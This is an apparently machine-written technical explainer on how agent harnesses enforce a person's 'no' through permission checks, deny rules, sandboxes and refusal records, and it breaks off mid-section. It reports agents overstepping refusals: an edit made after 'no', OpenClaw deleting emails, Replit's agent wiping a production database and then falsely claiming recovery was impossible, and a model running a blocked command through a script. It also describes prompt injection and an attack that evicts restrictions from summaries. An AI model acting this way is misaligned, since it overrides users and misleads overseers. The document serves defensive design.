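# How agent software can enforce a person's refusal instead of leaving it to the model

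## What happens when a person tells an agent no

An AI agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that acts on the model's output. The model produces text. Some of that text is a request to run a command or change a file, and the program, which engineers call the harness, carries the request out. Programmers use such agents to write and test software on their own computers, so a wrong action can overwrite work or delete data. A person can refuse an action by typing "no" into the conversation, or by choosing "No" when the harness pauses to ask. The two answers feel the same to the person who gives them, but they do very different things inside the software. ("Refusal" here always means the person's decision that an action must not run, never a model's declining of a request.)

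### The "Shall I implement it?" exchange

In March 2026 a programmer posted an exchange with a coding agent on the code-sharing site GitHub (bretonium, *Shall i implement it?*, 2026). The agent, which used the AI company Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had proposed a change to a program and asked whether to implement it. The programmer typed "no", and the agent made the change anyway.

Some readers on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, suspected a trick, since a hidden instruction file could have told the model to treat every "no" as a "yes". The author replied with a link to the full session, and a commenter named cwillu copied a passage from it into the thread, which the reader site frontpage carries. The passage comes from the model's visible reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers, and mentions no such instruction. The model noted the "no", then interpreted it as an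 objection to the question itself, "meaning 'just do it, stop asking'". It took a system reminder, "Your operational mode has changed from plan to build", as confirmation that the user wanted the work done.

The session appears to have run in OpenCode, an open-source harness for models from various companies, although several commenters blamed Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The session labels the reply "Build · claude-opus-4-6", and OpenCode's *Permissions* page lists "build" and "plan" among the agents that ship with the program. Commenters who had used OpenCode also recognised it.

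When the mode changed, the harness added a message that lifted a restriction but did not order the model to act. Two commenters were right that the harness had added a message about the mode. One described it as a message to "get started with build now", and the other, sgillen, guessed that the user had switched modes and then typed "no", which would make the failure "more like a harness problem than a model problem". The same message appears in the source code of another coding tool, tidev, where it continues, "You are permitted to make file changes". The autopilot mode of GitHub's Copilot CLI, by contrast, does give the model an order. According to GitHub's *The agent loop*, when the model stops before marking its task complete, the harness inserts a message in the user's name that includes the words "stop planning and start implementing".

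The model's misreading of "no" comes before the reminder in its reasoning, so the reminder seems to have strengthened an existing error. That inference depends on the reasoning text, which may not accurately show what drove the output. The author wrote in the thread that their intention needed no interpretation: "i decided that i don't want this functionality."

The commenters never settled whether to blame the model or the harness. The model clearly misread a plain word, but explaining why that one misreading was enough to change the files requires looking at the harness and how an agent runs.

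### The agent loop

A language model only receives and returns text, so it cannot open a file or run a command itself. The text it receives for one reply is its context, which the harness assembles afresh each time. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the context in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a list of items that holds general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on what the agent may touch, the current folder and finally the person's request. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from most to least weight, are system, developer, user and assistant.

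The model replies with either a message for the person or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`. When the harness receives a tool call, it runs its permission check, which is ordinary program code that decides whether to allow the call, ask a person or block it. If the call is allowed, the harness executes it, appends the output to the list as a tool result and sends the whole list back to the model.

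In Anthropic's example, a person asks an agent to fix some failing tests. The model first calls for a test run, which shows three failures. It then calls for two files, receives their contents, and calls for an edit and another test run. Once all the tests pass, it produces a message with no tool call. The harness shows the person this message and waits. Bolin calls all the work from the request to that final message a "turn", while Anthropic and GitHub use the word for a single pass around the loop.

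GitHub calls its harness "purely mechanical." The model requests a tool, and the program runs it and then queries the model again. A refusal can take effect at two points in this loop. It can be added to the context before the model replies, or it can block a tool call at the permission check after the model replies.

### A "no" typed into the conversation

The March exchange took the first route. Step by step, a typed refusal travels like this:

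1. The model's last message contains a question and no tool call. The turn is over, and the harness has no action waiting for approval.
2. The person types "no". The harness appends the word to the context as a user message and starts a new turn. Codex handles any typed reply this way, Bolin shows, whether it is a correction, a new task or a refusal.
3. The harness may add text of its own. OpenCode's *tweak* to its plan prompt, a small change in the source code, shows the program attaching its plan-mode reminder to the user's own message. The reminder about build mode probably arrived by the same path, in which case the model received the person's single word and the harness's notice side by side.
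4. The model replies. In the March exchange the reply led to changes in the files.
5. The permission check compares each tool call with the harness's rules. At the time, OpenCode set most permissions to "allow" by default. Unless the author had changed that setting, the edits went through without a question.
6. The harness makes the edits and appends the results to the context.

The "no" played no part in step 5. The harness keeps the entire conversation, including the "no", but its permission check does not search the conversation for refusals. The check does depend on the mode. In the current version of OpenCode, the plan agent has a rule that denies edits outside a folder for plans, and the build agent has no such rule. Leaving plan mode therefore changes what the check allows, and typing "no" a moment later does not change it back, because the "no" only changes what the model reads.

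Because of step 2, any typed reply, even a refusal, sets the model running again, whereas silence leaves the harness idle. One reader of bretonium's post advised never answering "no": "If I don't want an agent to do something, I don't respond." This is poor advice for anyone who wants the refusal to last, because silence records nothing and the next message reopens the matter.

### A "No" on a permission prompt

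A permission prompt looks like the same kind of question. The difference is that the harness's own code produces it, and the code is holding a specific action while it waits. Anthropic documents the sequence for Claude Code with a command that runs a project's tests:

1. The model produces a tool call for `npm test`.
2. The permission check finds that the command needs approval. The harness holds the call and shows the person the command, a short description and the possible answers. "Yes" approves this one call, another option also approves similar commands in future, and the last option is "No".
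3. The person chooses "No". The harness does not run the command.
4. If the person gave no comment and the prompt came from the main conversation, Claude Code stops the turn. If the person typed a comment, the harness sends it to the model as the reason for the denial, and work continues.
5. Where work continues, the model receives a tool result that reports the rejection in place of the test output. Its next reply may contain a different tool call.

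The model does not run between steps 1 and 3. It has already produced its output and will not run again until the harness sends another request, so how it would interpret the word "no" cannot affect the call that the harness is holding.

When a person denies a request, the harness usually passes the refusal to the model as text. Pocock's *Permission request* describes the common pattern, in which the harness reports the denial as a tool result and the model "reads the denial like any other tool result", then tries another approach or asks what the person would prefer. A harness from gradion-ai instead ends the turn and sets a data field, `approval_rejected`, to true, so the surrounding application can detect the refusal without interpreting any prose.

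The click also covers less than people may expect. It stops the call on the screen, and OpenCode also rejects every other request pending in the session, but the refusal doesn't cover a call the model makes a minute later. In the frontpage thread, a user named alpb described blocking a command in Claude Code with a hook, a small program that the harness runs before a tool call. Every day, alpb sees the model write the blocked command into a script and run the script instead. The hook stops the call it recognises, but the script reaches the computer as a different call. Stopping that takes a stored rule or a limit on what any running command can do.

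### In-band refusal and out-of-band enforcement

Engineers call a control signal in-band if it travels through the same channel as the content, and out-of-band if it has its own channel. Old telephone networks, for example, used in-band signals when they sent switching tones down the line that carried the voices.

An **in-band refusal** exists only as text in the model's context, so its effect depends on how the model interprets it. With **out-of-band enforcement**, the harness or the operating system blocks the action regardless of what the model writes. The March 2026 "no" was entirely in-band. It answered a question that looked like a permission prompt, but the model had generated that question as part of a message, and no mechanism enforced the answer.

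A single refusal can have both out-of-band and in-band parts. Suppose an agent requests a command that would alter a database, and the person chooses "No" and adds the comment "never touch the production database". The harness blocks the pending command out-of-band, but passes the comment to the model in-band, as text. The person has good reason to think they have set a rule, yet the harness has enforced only the refusal of that one command. To judge how strong a refusal is, a reviewer has to ask which parts of it the software itself will enforce.

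It often makes sense to tell the model about a restriction and also enforce it in software. In plan mode, OpenCode's reminder states that the model "MUST NOT make any edits", and a rule on the plan agent blocks edits outside the plans folder. Without the reminder, the model would waste effort on calls that fail. The rule is still needed to protect the files because models misread text for several reasons besides the one in this exchange.

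### What "state" means

Out-of-band enforcement requires state, which is data that the harness stores and checks before it acts, and that the model cannot rewrite. This state includes the call waiting for an answer, the current permission mode, saved approvals, and any deny rules, which block every matching call. According to Anthropic, instructions in a prompt or in the project's file of standing instructions shape what the model attempts in Claude Code, but they do not change what the harness allows.

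Data counts as state in this sense if the permission check reads it. Storage alone is not enough, because the harness also keeps the conversation history on the same computer as the permission rules. A harness can copy state into the context. In Codex, Bolin writes, the program adds a message to inform the model when someone changes the approval mode. The mode itself stays the same even if the model misreads that message or the harness later drops it to save space. But a "no" in the conversation becomes state only if the harness has code that records it, or if the person uses a control such as a button or a rule.

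Keeping the model from rewriting the data takes work. When a person tells Claude Code to stop asking about a command, the harness saves the approval in `.claude/settings.local.json`, an ordinary file that normally sits inside the project the agent is editing. Partly for this reason, Anthropic treats the `.claude` folder as a protected path, and writes to it normally bring up a prompt. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the harness skips that prompt too, so the agent can write to the folder that holds its own permissions. Anthropic advises using this mode only in isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent cannot cause damage.

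## Finding where a refusal given as text can fail

For a typed refusal to work, it must be in the context when the model produces its next tool call, and the model must follow it. After an unwanted action, a builder should first check the last request the harness sent to the model before that action. If the refusal is missing from that request, either the harness dropped it while shortening the conversation or the agent that acted never received it. If the refusal is there, the model misread it or gave more weight to other text.

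### Ambiguous refusals

The "no" in the March 2026 exchange was clear to every human reader, but many refusals are ambiguous. "Don't touch the database" might forbid both reading and writing or only writing, and it might apply for an afternoon or permanently. Someone who types "do not do that" while an agent works through a series of commands has not said which command they mean or whether the agent may run the others.

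Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that a better model would not remove the problem, because only the person knows some of the missing information. An action can look relevant to the task and still cross a boundary nobody has put into words. Their position paper, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, draws on 59 studies and 21 agent products. It cites an experiment in which agents that could ask clarifying questions did up to 74% better than agents that could not.

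A "No" on a permission prompt avoids part of the difficulty because it refers to the one call on the screen. A person who types a refusal has to specify the action, its target, and how long the refusal lasts.

### Competing instructions

A person's refusal shares the context with a lot of text that urges the model to act. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists thirty design decisions from building one desktop harness and testing ten others. The failures it describes include a prompt that contains both "hold off on tests" and "run the tests", and an automatic "do the work now" message that takes effect even when the person has only asked a question. Joshi recommends assembling the real prompt for every kind of session and checking it for contradictions. A builder can't list every refusal in advance, but can at least find the sentences in the harness that push for action regardless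 of what the person has said.

After a failure, it is hard to rule out that another instruction competed with the refusal. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. Another user suspected that standing instructions to be proactive were the cause. Yue had a different explanation, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she told the user she had already deleted all the instructions of that kind she could find, and added, "Maybe I missed something".

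### Compaction

When a conversation approaches the model's context limit, the harness has a model summarise it, discards the original and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. Yue's instruction had worked on a small test inbox. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, she wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction".

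Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, turned the incident into an experiment. They gave an agent built on the model gpt-oss-120b tools to list, read and delete emails, asked it for suggestions, and told it "don't act until I tell you to." After compaction, they sent the agent a scripted request to carry on, which did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

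The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions followed in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost it and in 2 of the 25 that kept it, so the missing instruction is the likely cause. When the experimenters restated the instruction right after compaction, deletions still occurred in 13 sessions. The summaries may explain these deletions too. In one session that the paper reproduces, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a task of deleting promotional mail, so a restated refusal would have contradicted the task in the summary.

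The same team inserted instructions of this kind into long conversations and found that the summaries kept 17% of them on average. Most of the summarising models were small, and the team stitched many of the conversations together from unrelated ones. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, used stronger models in OpenCode and found smaller but still serious losses. One task was to rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and by the tenth about two were missing. In real sessions between programmers and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as it dropped descriptions of what to build.

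The difference arises because an agent that forgets its progress can reread its own files, whereas "don't touch the billing code" exists only in the conversation. For the two models with the largest context limits, task scores hardly changed when the experimenters made compaction more frequent. A builder who measures only whether the agent finishes its work will therefore miss the loss of the refusal.

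A model may also give an early refusal less weight as the conversation grows, even while the refusal is still in the context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this effect, which other researchers have reported, from deletion by compaction. A reminder may help in either case, but the harness can issue one only if it has kept a copy of the refusal outside the context.

**Clicked decisions can disappear too.** Joshi's design keeps a person's typed messages word for word through every compaction, up to a size limit. But a probe of what survives showed that compaction had dropped a decision made by clicking an option. The harness had stored the decision as a tool result rather than as the person's words, so the protection did not cover it. Joshi marks the finding as "Believed" rather than "Tested", meaning no recorded test fully confirms it.

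The same cause could easily arise elsewhere, because harnesses usually also report a "No" on a permission prompt as a tool result, and some clear old tool results to save space. In the version of clearing that Salle and colleagues tested, the harness replaces older outputs with a note that it has cleared the content. The refused call still never ran, but the model may have no record of the refusal and request the action again.

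Compaction can weaken even a check by a separate model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called the action classifier judges proposed tool calls in place of the person. If someone types "don't push", the classifier blocks matching actions until the person lifts the restriction. But Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that the harness does not store such boundaries as rules. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so a boundary can be lost when compaction removes the message that stated it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a hard guarantee.

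### Text from files and web pages

Agents read documents that other people wrote, and the contents enter the same context as the refusal. An hour after a person tells an agent to leave the database alone, the agent may read a setup guide with an instruction to update the database after every change. An attacker can also plant such an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. The person may even have authorised the agent to follow it by accident. Wang, Li and Tian give the example of a request to "read the file and follow its instructions".

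They object on the same grounds to written policies in files of standing instructions. The planted text influences the same model that has to follow the policy, so the arrangement is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". A second model acting as judge may be open to the same manipulation.

Harnesses can put markers around outside text to label it as data. Joshi's tests confirmed that the harness can stop a web page claiming "the user has approved this" from ever counting as consent in the permission check. The page can still sway the model, which Joshi treats as a separate effect, and nobody has settled whether the markers reduce that influence.

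An attacker can remove a refusal without contradicting it. *Governance Decay* describes a "Compaction-Eviction Attack", in which hostile text causes the summary to omit a legitimate restriction. A reviewer who looks only at the final request would see what looks like ordinary compaction, and would need the conversation from before the summary to find the cause.

### Refusals that never arrive

A main agent can hand part of its work to a helper agent with its own context. According to Joshi, harnesses either copy the conversation into that context or give the helper a fresh brief. The refusal is missing from the copy if compaction has removed it, and from the brief if whoever writes it, usually the main model, leaves it out. Joshi also once saw a harness truncate a long brief under a general rule for very long messages. A helper that never receives the refusal is not disobeying it when it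 takes the refused action. A deny rule still blocks the action, provided the harness runs the helper's calls through the same permission check.

Timing can have the same effect. While OpenClaw was deleting Yue's mail, she typed "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", a minute apart, according to the screenshot description Willison published. OpenClaw kept running commands. The screenshot does not show whether the model had received the messages. Some harnesses hold anything a person types until the current turn ends, so a typed "stop" would not interrupt that turn. A stop button that the harness acts on directly does not have to wait for the model.

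### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent. Replit is a service that writes and hosts software from plain-language requests. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission. Fortune (2025) described the system as being in a "code and action freeze", but Replit had no setting for this. The freeze consisted of messages to the agent, eleven of them warnings in capital letters. According to SaaStr's account, enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture".

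On the ninth day the agent deleted the production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, gives the command as `npm run db:push` and describes it as a destructive change sent straight to the live system. The agent needed no special access. SaaStr had not realised that the application used one database for both development and live data.

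When Lemkin questioned the agent, it produced a confession that it had run commands without authorisation, "panicked" at empty query results and violated explicit instructions. A model generates such an explanation after the event, and it may have little to do with the cause. The agent had received eleven warnings, so ambiguity is an unlikely cause. Compaction is possible after more than 100 hours of work, but none of these accounts shows what the context contained when the agent ran the command.

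The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, was impossible because it had destroyed every version. Lemkin posted on 19 July that the rollback had worked after all, according to the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), a copy of a report by the news site The Register. Fortune describes the recovery as manual. TechTarget reports that Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Lemkin later told Fortune that the mistake had been to believe the agent's account of the damage without checking it.

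Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July. The agent broke it within seconds of his posting that such freezes could not be enforced.

Masad announced that Replit would separate development and production databases automatically, improve rollback, give the agent the missing documentation and add a mode for planning without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases was a stronger protection because it did not depend on the agent following instructions. Replit's current documentation says that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. However, when a person publishes the application, Replit updates the structure of the production database to match any changes the agent has made in development. It flags changes that could remove data and waits for the person's approval.

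The slides from Texas sum up the original arrangement in one line: "the freeze was words; the credentials were real".

### An experiment with a search tool

A harness that reports a refusal to the model as a tool result relies on the model to respond sensibly. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (October 2026), Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran measured how much that response varies. They gave seven agents a tool that searches 21 million Wikipedia passages. They ran each of 557 questions from two collections (257 from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA) twice, once with the full index and once without the passages that answer it. An ordinary search tool returns its best matches even when none is relevant. Theirs could return a refusal, in one of five wordings, whenever the answer was missing. The agent was then supposed to abstain, for instance by answering "unknown".

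The results below compare a refusal with the explanation that the search had found nothing reliable and the index might lack the information against a system prompt instructing the model to answer "unknown" when it had no supporting evidence. All figures are abstention rates on the unanswerable questions.

| Agents | Ordinary tool | Instruction in the prompt | Refusal from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
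| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 (average) | 24.4% | 32.3% | 83.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 (average) | 1.4% | 17.3% | 3.2% |

For the three agents in the first row, wrong answers fell from an average of 64.5% to 10.5%, but abstention varied widely, reaching 97% for the two Qwen models and only 57% for Haiku. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the tool's refusal had almost no effect, and the prompt worked better. Another agent, Search-R1, whose training never rewarded answering "unknown", abstained in less than 1% of cases. In 72% of its wrong runs, its reasoning included a finding that the tool had never returned.

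These results do not show that Sonnet and Opus ignore a person's refusal. The tool reported that information was missing, and nobody had forbidden the agent to answer. Both models answered from memory, which is a defensible response to a failed search, and were right on 39% of the unanswerable questions. The experiment also cannot show whether an agent would look for another way to take an action that someone had refused, because it involved no person's decision, no action with lasting effects and at most eight searches per question.

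In the experiment, one short message in a tool result had a nearly complete effect on some models and nearly none on others. The better place for the instruction also differed between models, and the more capable models were not the more responsive ones. A builder who has tuned a refusal message on one model therefore has to test it again before switching to another, even a stronger one.

### Where text is enough

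A typed refusal can still work. In the inbox experiment, the agent respected "don't act until I tell you to" in all 100 sessions as long as the original conversation was intact. Text can also express things that rules cannot. Wang, Li and Tian, who have doubts about relying on the model, point out that judging whether "delete all .tmp files in the project directory" is safe requires an understanding of the project. A list of forbidden commands does not include that understanding.

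Suppose a programmer types, "Leave the billing code alone this week, the auditors are reading it, but fix the typo on the invoice page if you're in there." The sentence contains a reason, an exception and an end date. The reason extends the refusal to cases the programmer did not list, such as reformatting the whole project, which would change the billing files. A rule that blocks edits to the folder would enforce the refusal more reliably, but it would also block the typo fix and would still be in place next month.

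Rules also leave gaps. Wang, Li and Tian cite a system that uses a language model to write safety rules, and it missed nearly 30% of the rules the situations required. People who write their own rules have to foresee what might go wrong, and few will do so for every passing preference.

Stating a refusal as text is the sensible choice when a mistake is easy to undo. If the agent adds an unwanted function to a project under version control, the programmer can see the change by comparing the files and revert it. Writing a rule would often take more effort than fixing the occasional mistake. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* similarly suggests starting with project instructions for conventions and a message in the conversation for a one-off boundary, and keeps deny rules for actions that must never run.

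### Which refusals need enforcement

Whether a refusal needs enforcement depends on what someone would have to do to put things right if the model ignored it completely. The UT Austin lecture similarly sorts an agent's actions by their consequences and by whether anyone can reverse them.

| The refusal | If the model ignores it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't add that feature" | The programmer reverts an edit | Text |
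| "Don't push until I've reviewed it" | Colleagues may build on unreviewed code | A rule that forces a permission prompt |
| "Don't email the customers" | Nobody can recall the messages | A block on sending, or approval of each exact message |
| "Leave the live database alone" | Data may be gone for good | A block, and no write access for the agent |

A refusal needs more than text if it has to last through a long session, if helper agents will do part of the work, or if the agent will read material from strangers. It also needs more than text if the agent runs unattended, because a mistake that takes a minute to undo can grow for hours before anyone notices.

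The person making this judgment should count an action as reversible only if they have seen the recovery work. Lemkin's data was recoverable, but while the database was missing, his only source of information about recovery was the agent, which wrongly told him the data could not be recovered.

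## Blocking the refused action and keeping the refusal in force

To enforce a refusal, a harness needs a check that blocks the action and a record of the refusal so the check also blocks later attempts.

A programmer's agent is working on code in Git, a version-control program. The team keeps a shared copy of the code on a server, called the remote repository, and a "push" sends new work there. An ordinary push adds to a branch's history, while a forced push replaces that history and can discard work that colleagues have already sent. On Monday the programmer told the harness to stop asking about pushes, so it saved a standing approval for commands that begin with `git push`. The project's settings also require the harness to always ask about forced pushes. On Thursday the agent reorganises its own work, and the server rejects an ordinary push because the two histories no longer match. The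 model then requests `git push --force origin main`. The harness shows a permission prompt, and the programmer chooses "No".

The command does not run, but the model or a helper agent may call for it again.

### The permission check

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, treat every tool call as a proposal that the host program has to authorise. The code that does so can be short:

```
check(call):
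    action = normalise(call)
    if action matches a deny rule:    block
    if action matches an ask rule:    ask the person
    if action matches an allow rule:  run
    otherwise:                        use the default
```

The check applies the first rule that matches. Thursday's command matched both Monday's allow rule and the project's ask rule, and the prompt appeared because the check tries ask rules before allow rules. Once the harness stores the programmer's refusal as a deny rule, the check blocks forced pushes before it reaches either of those rules.

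Claude Code uses this order, and Anthropic says that a more specific rule gets no priority. A deny rule for all `aws` commands also blocks `aws s3 ls`, even if an allow rule names that command exactly. A person who wants an exception to a refusal therefore has to narrow the deny rule instead of adding an allow rule, but a reviewer can check whether a refusal holds by reading only the deny rules.

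Deny rules also have to come before everything else in the harness that can approve a call, including permission modes, hooks, action classifiers and saved approvals. Joshi requires this of every harness but reports that Joshi's own harness does not do it. Claude Code applies deny rules whatever a hook returns. The one exception is that, depending on the user's set-up, an installed extension called a mod can sometimes approve a call that a deny rule refuses.

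The check has to put a call into a standard form before comparing it with the rules, because one line of shell text can contain several commands, and a command can start another. Claude Code splits such lines into separate commands and removes certain wrappers, so a rule about `npm test` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`, which runs the same tests with a time limit.

Software should normalise actions more loosely when checking them against refusals than against approvals. In Claude Code, a deny rule blocks a combined command if any part matches, but a combined command runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed. If a file path links to a file elsewhere, a deny rule applies when either location matches, and an allow rule applies only when both do. Joshi's harness reads each shell command twice, strictly to approve it and permissively to refuse it, because no single reading can be both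 exact enough for approval and broad enough for refusal. The drawback is more prompts for unusual but harmless commands.

The default covers calls that match no rule. If someone is present, the harness can ask them whether to allow the call. In a scheduled run at night, it should block the call at once, because nobody would be there to answer. *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed permissions, denies a call whenever the permission is missing or expired, it cannot verify the signature, or the tool is unknown. It also denies calls when its list of withdrawn permissions is older than a set limit. Engineers call this failing closed. A harness should also fail closed when it cannot read its deny rules, because it can no longer check calls against what the person has refused.

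### Every action has to pass through the check

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes complete mediation among its principles for secure design. This principle requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. If the software checks only nine of an agent's ten tools, it can't block a refused action taken through the tenth.

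*CONTINUITY* (2026) demonstrates the point with a system of signed permits. As a control, its test set-up includes one route to the protected action that bypasses the permits. The action went through on that route, even though every mechanism on the normal route worked correctly. The experimenters supplied the attacks directly, so no language model took part.

Builders can easily create a second route to a refused action by accident. For example, a harness may run shell commands in a sandbox while its own file tools, which run inside the harness process, ignore the sandbox's limits. Joshi recommends a test that goes through the harness's full list of tools, commands and settings and fails on any entry without a declared outcome. The list can also change after the test is written. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a fresh approval, or a new limit on scope,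 each time an outside tool server adds or redefines a tool, because the agent then gains new powers without any change to its code.

A stronger method is to close the other routes. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) places tool processes in a group, and the Linux kernel blocks every network connection from that group except one to the gate, the component that approves outside effects. A tool that tries to contact another server directly gets an error from the operating system. This covers only effects that travel over the network, so changes to local files need a separate limit.

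### A test of an external check

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026), first published in August 2026, reports a test comparing what models attempt with what an external check lets through. The agents had a tool for deleting all files, and a forged record in their context pushed them to use it. The program that ran the tools required a valid token (a signed permission that expires) before deleting anything. Each condition had 316 to 450 trials. The attempt rates below are the corrected ones from October 2026.

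| Model | Attempted the forbidden call | Forbidden calls that ran |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Leong describes the zeros in the last column as true "by construction". The program reaches the deletion code only if it finds a valid token, and the forbidden calls had none. As long as the check works and there is no other route to the deletion code, a call without a valid token cannot run, whatever the model writes. The zeros therefore do not measure how well the check resists attack, and more trials would not make them more convincing. The trials could only have revealed a programming error or an unchecked route.

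The measured attempt rates show that three of the models would have deleted the files if the decision had been left to them. Claude Haiku 4.5 never made the deletion call, so its trials did not test the check.

A check that blocked everything would also produce a column of zeros, so Leong also ran trials with authorised deletions. These went through in 97.5% to 98.2% of cases for the three models that attempted them.

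A later version of the test used real folders and gave the agents tokens limited to one of them. Models made 83 attempts to delete something outside that folder, and the check denied them all. In 34 of these attempts, the path appeared to be inside the permitted folder but led outside it, so a simple text comparison would have allowed them. The check caught them because it found each path's real location before deciding. Enforcing a refusal requires the same kind of normalising.

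The scope of a permission mattered just as much. In 31 of 42 other trials, planted instructions got a model to delete files inside the permitted folder, and the check allowed the deletions because the token covered those files.

No person refused anything in these experiments. The check blocked calls because they lacked permission, and the prototype had no way to withdraw a permission once issued. A harness that has to enforce a person's refusal halfway through a task needs at least a way to withdraw permissions.

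### Removing a tool, blocking a call and confining a command

A harness can apply a refusal before the model produces a call, when the call arrives or while a command is running.

The harness can block a tool before the model calls it by leaving the tool out of the list it sends to the model. In Claude Code, a deny rule that consists only of a tool's name does this. The model then has no description of the tool and little reason to request it, so it makes fewer failed attempts. But removing a tool also blocks its acceptable uses. To prevent forced pushes this way, the programmer would have to remove the shell, and the agent could then no longer run the tests.

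A rule that matches specific calls is more precise. `Bash(git push --force*)` blocks commands that begin with `git push --force` but leaves the shell available. But a rule that matches a command's text does not cover every form of the action. Anthropic says that such a rule covers the form the model usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program." UT Austin's lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* call these patterns guardrails against accidents. They are still worth having because many unwanted actions are accidents.

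A sandbox limits what a command and any program it starts can reach, however the command is written. But it works with files and network addresses and has no information about purpose, so if it lets the agent contact the Git server at all, it will usually allow a forced push as well as an ordinary one. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* explains that network controls can normally identify a connection's destination, but can restrict a particular operation only if the protocol exposes it.

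The most reliable place to block the forced push is the server. An administrator can configure a Git server to reject forced pushes to a branch, or give the agent read-only credentials. Either limit works even if the harness has a bug.

Some researchers put the check between the tool call and the operating system. *Kairos* (2026) monitors the input and output of the agent's isolated environment, arguing that a monitor for tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. It can block one harmful operation inside a command and let the rest finish. But when its prepared profile does not cover a request, a language model judges whether the operation is necessary and safe. A person's refusal should not depend on that judgment, so such a harness would need to apply the refusal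 as a fixed rule before consulting the model.

A builder should combine these methods for an important refusal. The matching rule blocks the usual form of the action early, when the harness can still explain the block clearly, and the sandbox or server blocks forms that the rule misses.

### The refusal record

Models sometimes repeat blocked calls. *AgentLTL* (2026) tested agents with a harness that blocked calls that broke a required procedure and warned the model each time. The models usually gave up the call. For one group of rules, about how the agent obtained the inputs to its calls, they repeated the same call on the next turn 4.08% of the time. One model triggered about 47,000 of those warnings, so that rate amounts to well over a thousand repeated calls. These calls broke procedural rules, not a person's refusal, but a harness that stops enforcing a refusal after one block would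 face the same repetition.

The record has to contain enough detail for the permission check to apply the refusal without asking a model what the person meant. For the forced push it might look like this:

| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Request id | 118 |
| Exact action | `git push --force origin main`, with the folder and the server's address |
| Who refused | The programmer, at the permission prompt |
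| Scope | All forced pushes to this repository, by any agent working on the task |
| Expiry | Friday at 18:00, after the release |
| Who may lift it | The programmer or the repository's maintainer |

**The request id ties an answer to one prompt.** Joshi warns about harnesses that keep a single slot for the "current request". If a new request replaces the old one just as the person clicks, the answer can apply to an action they never saw. With an id, the harness can reject an answer to a request that is unknown or already answered.

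The harness should save the exact action before it shows the prompt. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) stores the call with all its inputs and, on approval, resumes from that copy so that nothing can change in between. Silverlock's design also freezes the request, then authorises and runs the frozen version. If the person refuses, they can check the copy later to see what they turned down, and the harness can use it as a starting point for a wider rule.

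"Who refused" is included because a call can also fail because of a stored rule, a permission mode or a safety check, or because there is no one to ask. Each cause has a different remedy. The harness also needs this distinction to give the model an accurate reply, which the next section covers.

Approvals should expire by default, but refusals should last until somebody lifts them or a date the person has chosen arrives. This is because an unwanted action may run if a refusal lapses too early, whereas the early lapse of an approval only causes an extra prompt. When the example refusal ends on Friday, the project's ask rule takes over and the next forced push brings up a prompt. Without that ask rule, Monday's approval of all pushes would apply again, and a forced push would run without a prompt. A harness should therefore replace an expired refusal with an ask rule, unless the person has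 chosen something else.

The agent must never be able to lift a refusal. The harness has to verify that the request to lift it came through a control that only an authorised person can use, such as a settings page behind their login. Joshi suggests testing this by sending the same settings request with the person's credentials and then with the agent's; only the person's should succeed. *Mandato* keeps a permanent log that people correct by adding entries rather than editing old ones. If a harness follows that practice, lifting a refusal creates a new entry, and a reviewer can still see who refused what and when.

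Silverlock goes further: once the policy has removed a power, nobody can restore it during that task. Work that needs the power has to start as a new, separately authorised task. This makes sense for the main risk Silverlock addresses, which is that an agent that has read confidential data could send it elsewhere. It would be too strict for a programmer who clicked "No" by mistake and should be able to undo it without starting over.

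### The states of a request

A request for approval starts as pending and can change only in these ways:

```
pending  --> approved    the person says yes
pending  --> refused     the person says no
pending  --> withdrawn   someone presses Stop or closes the session
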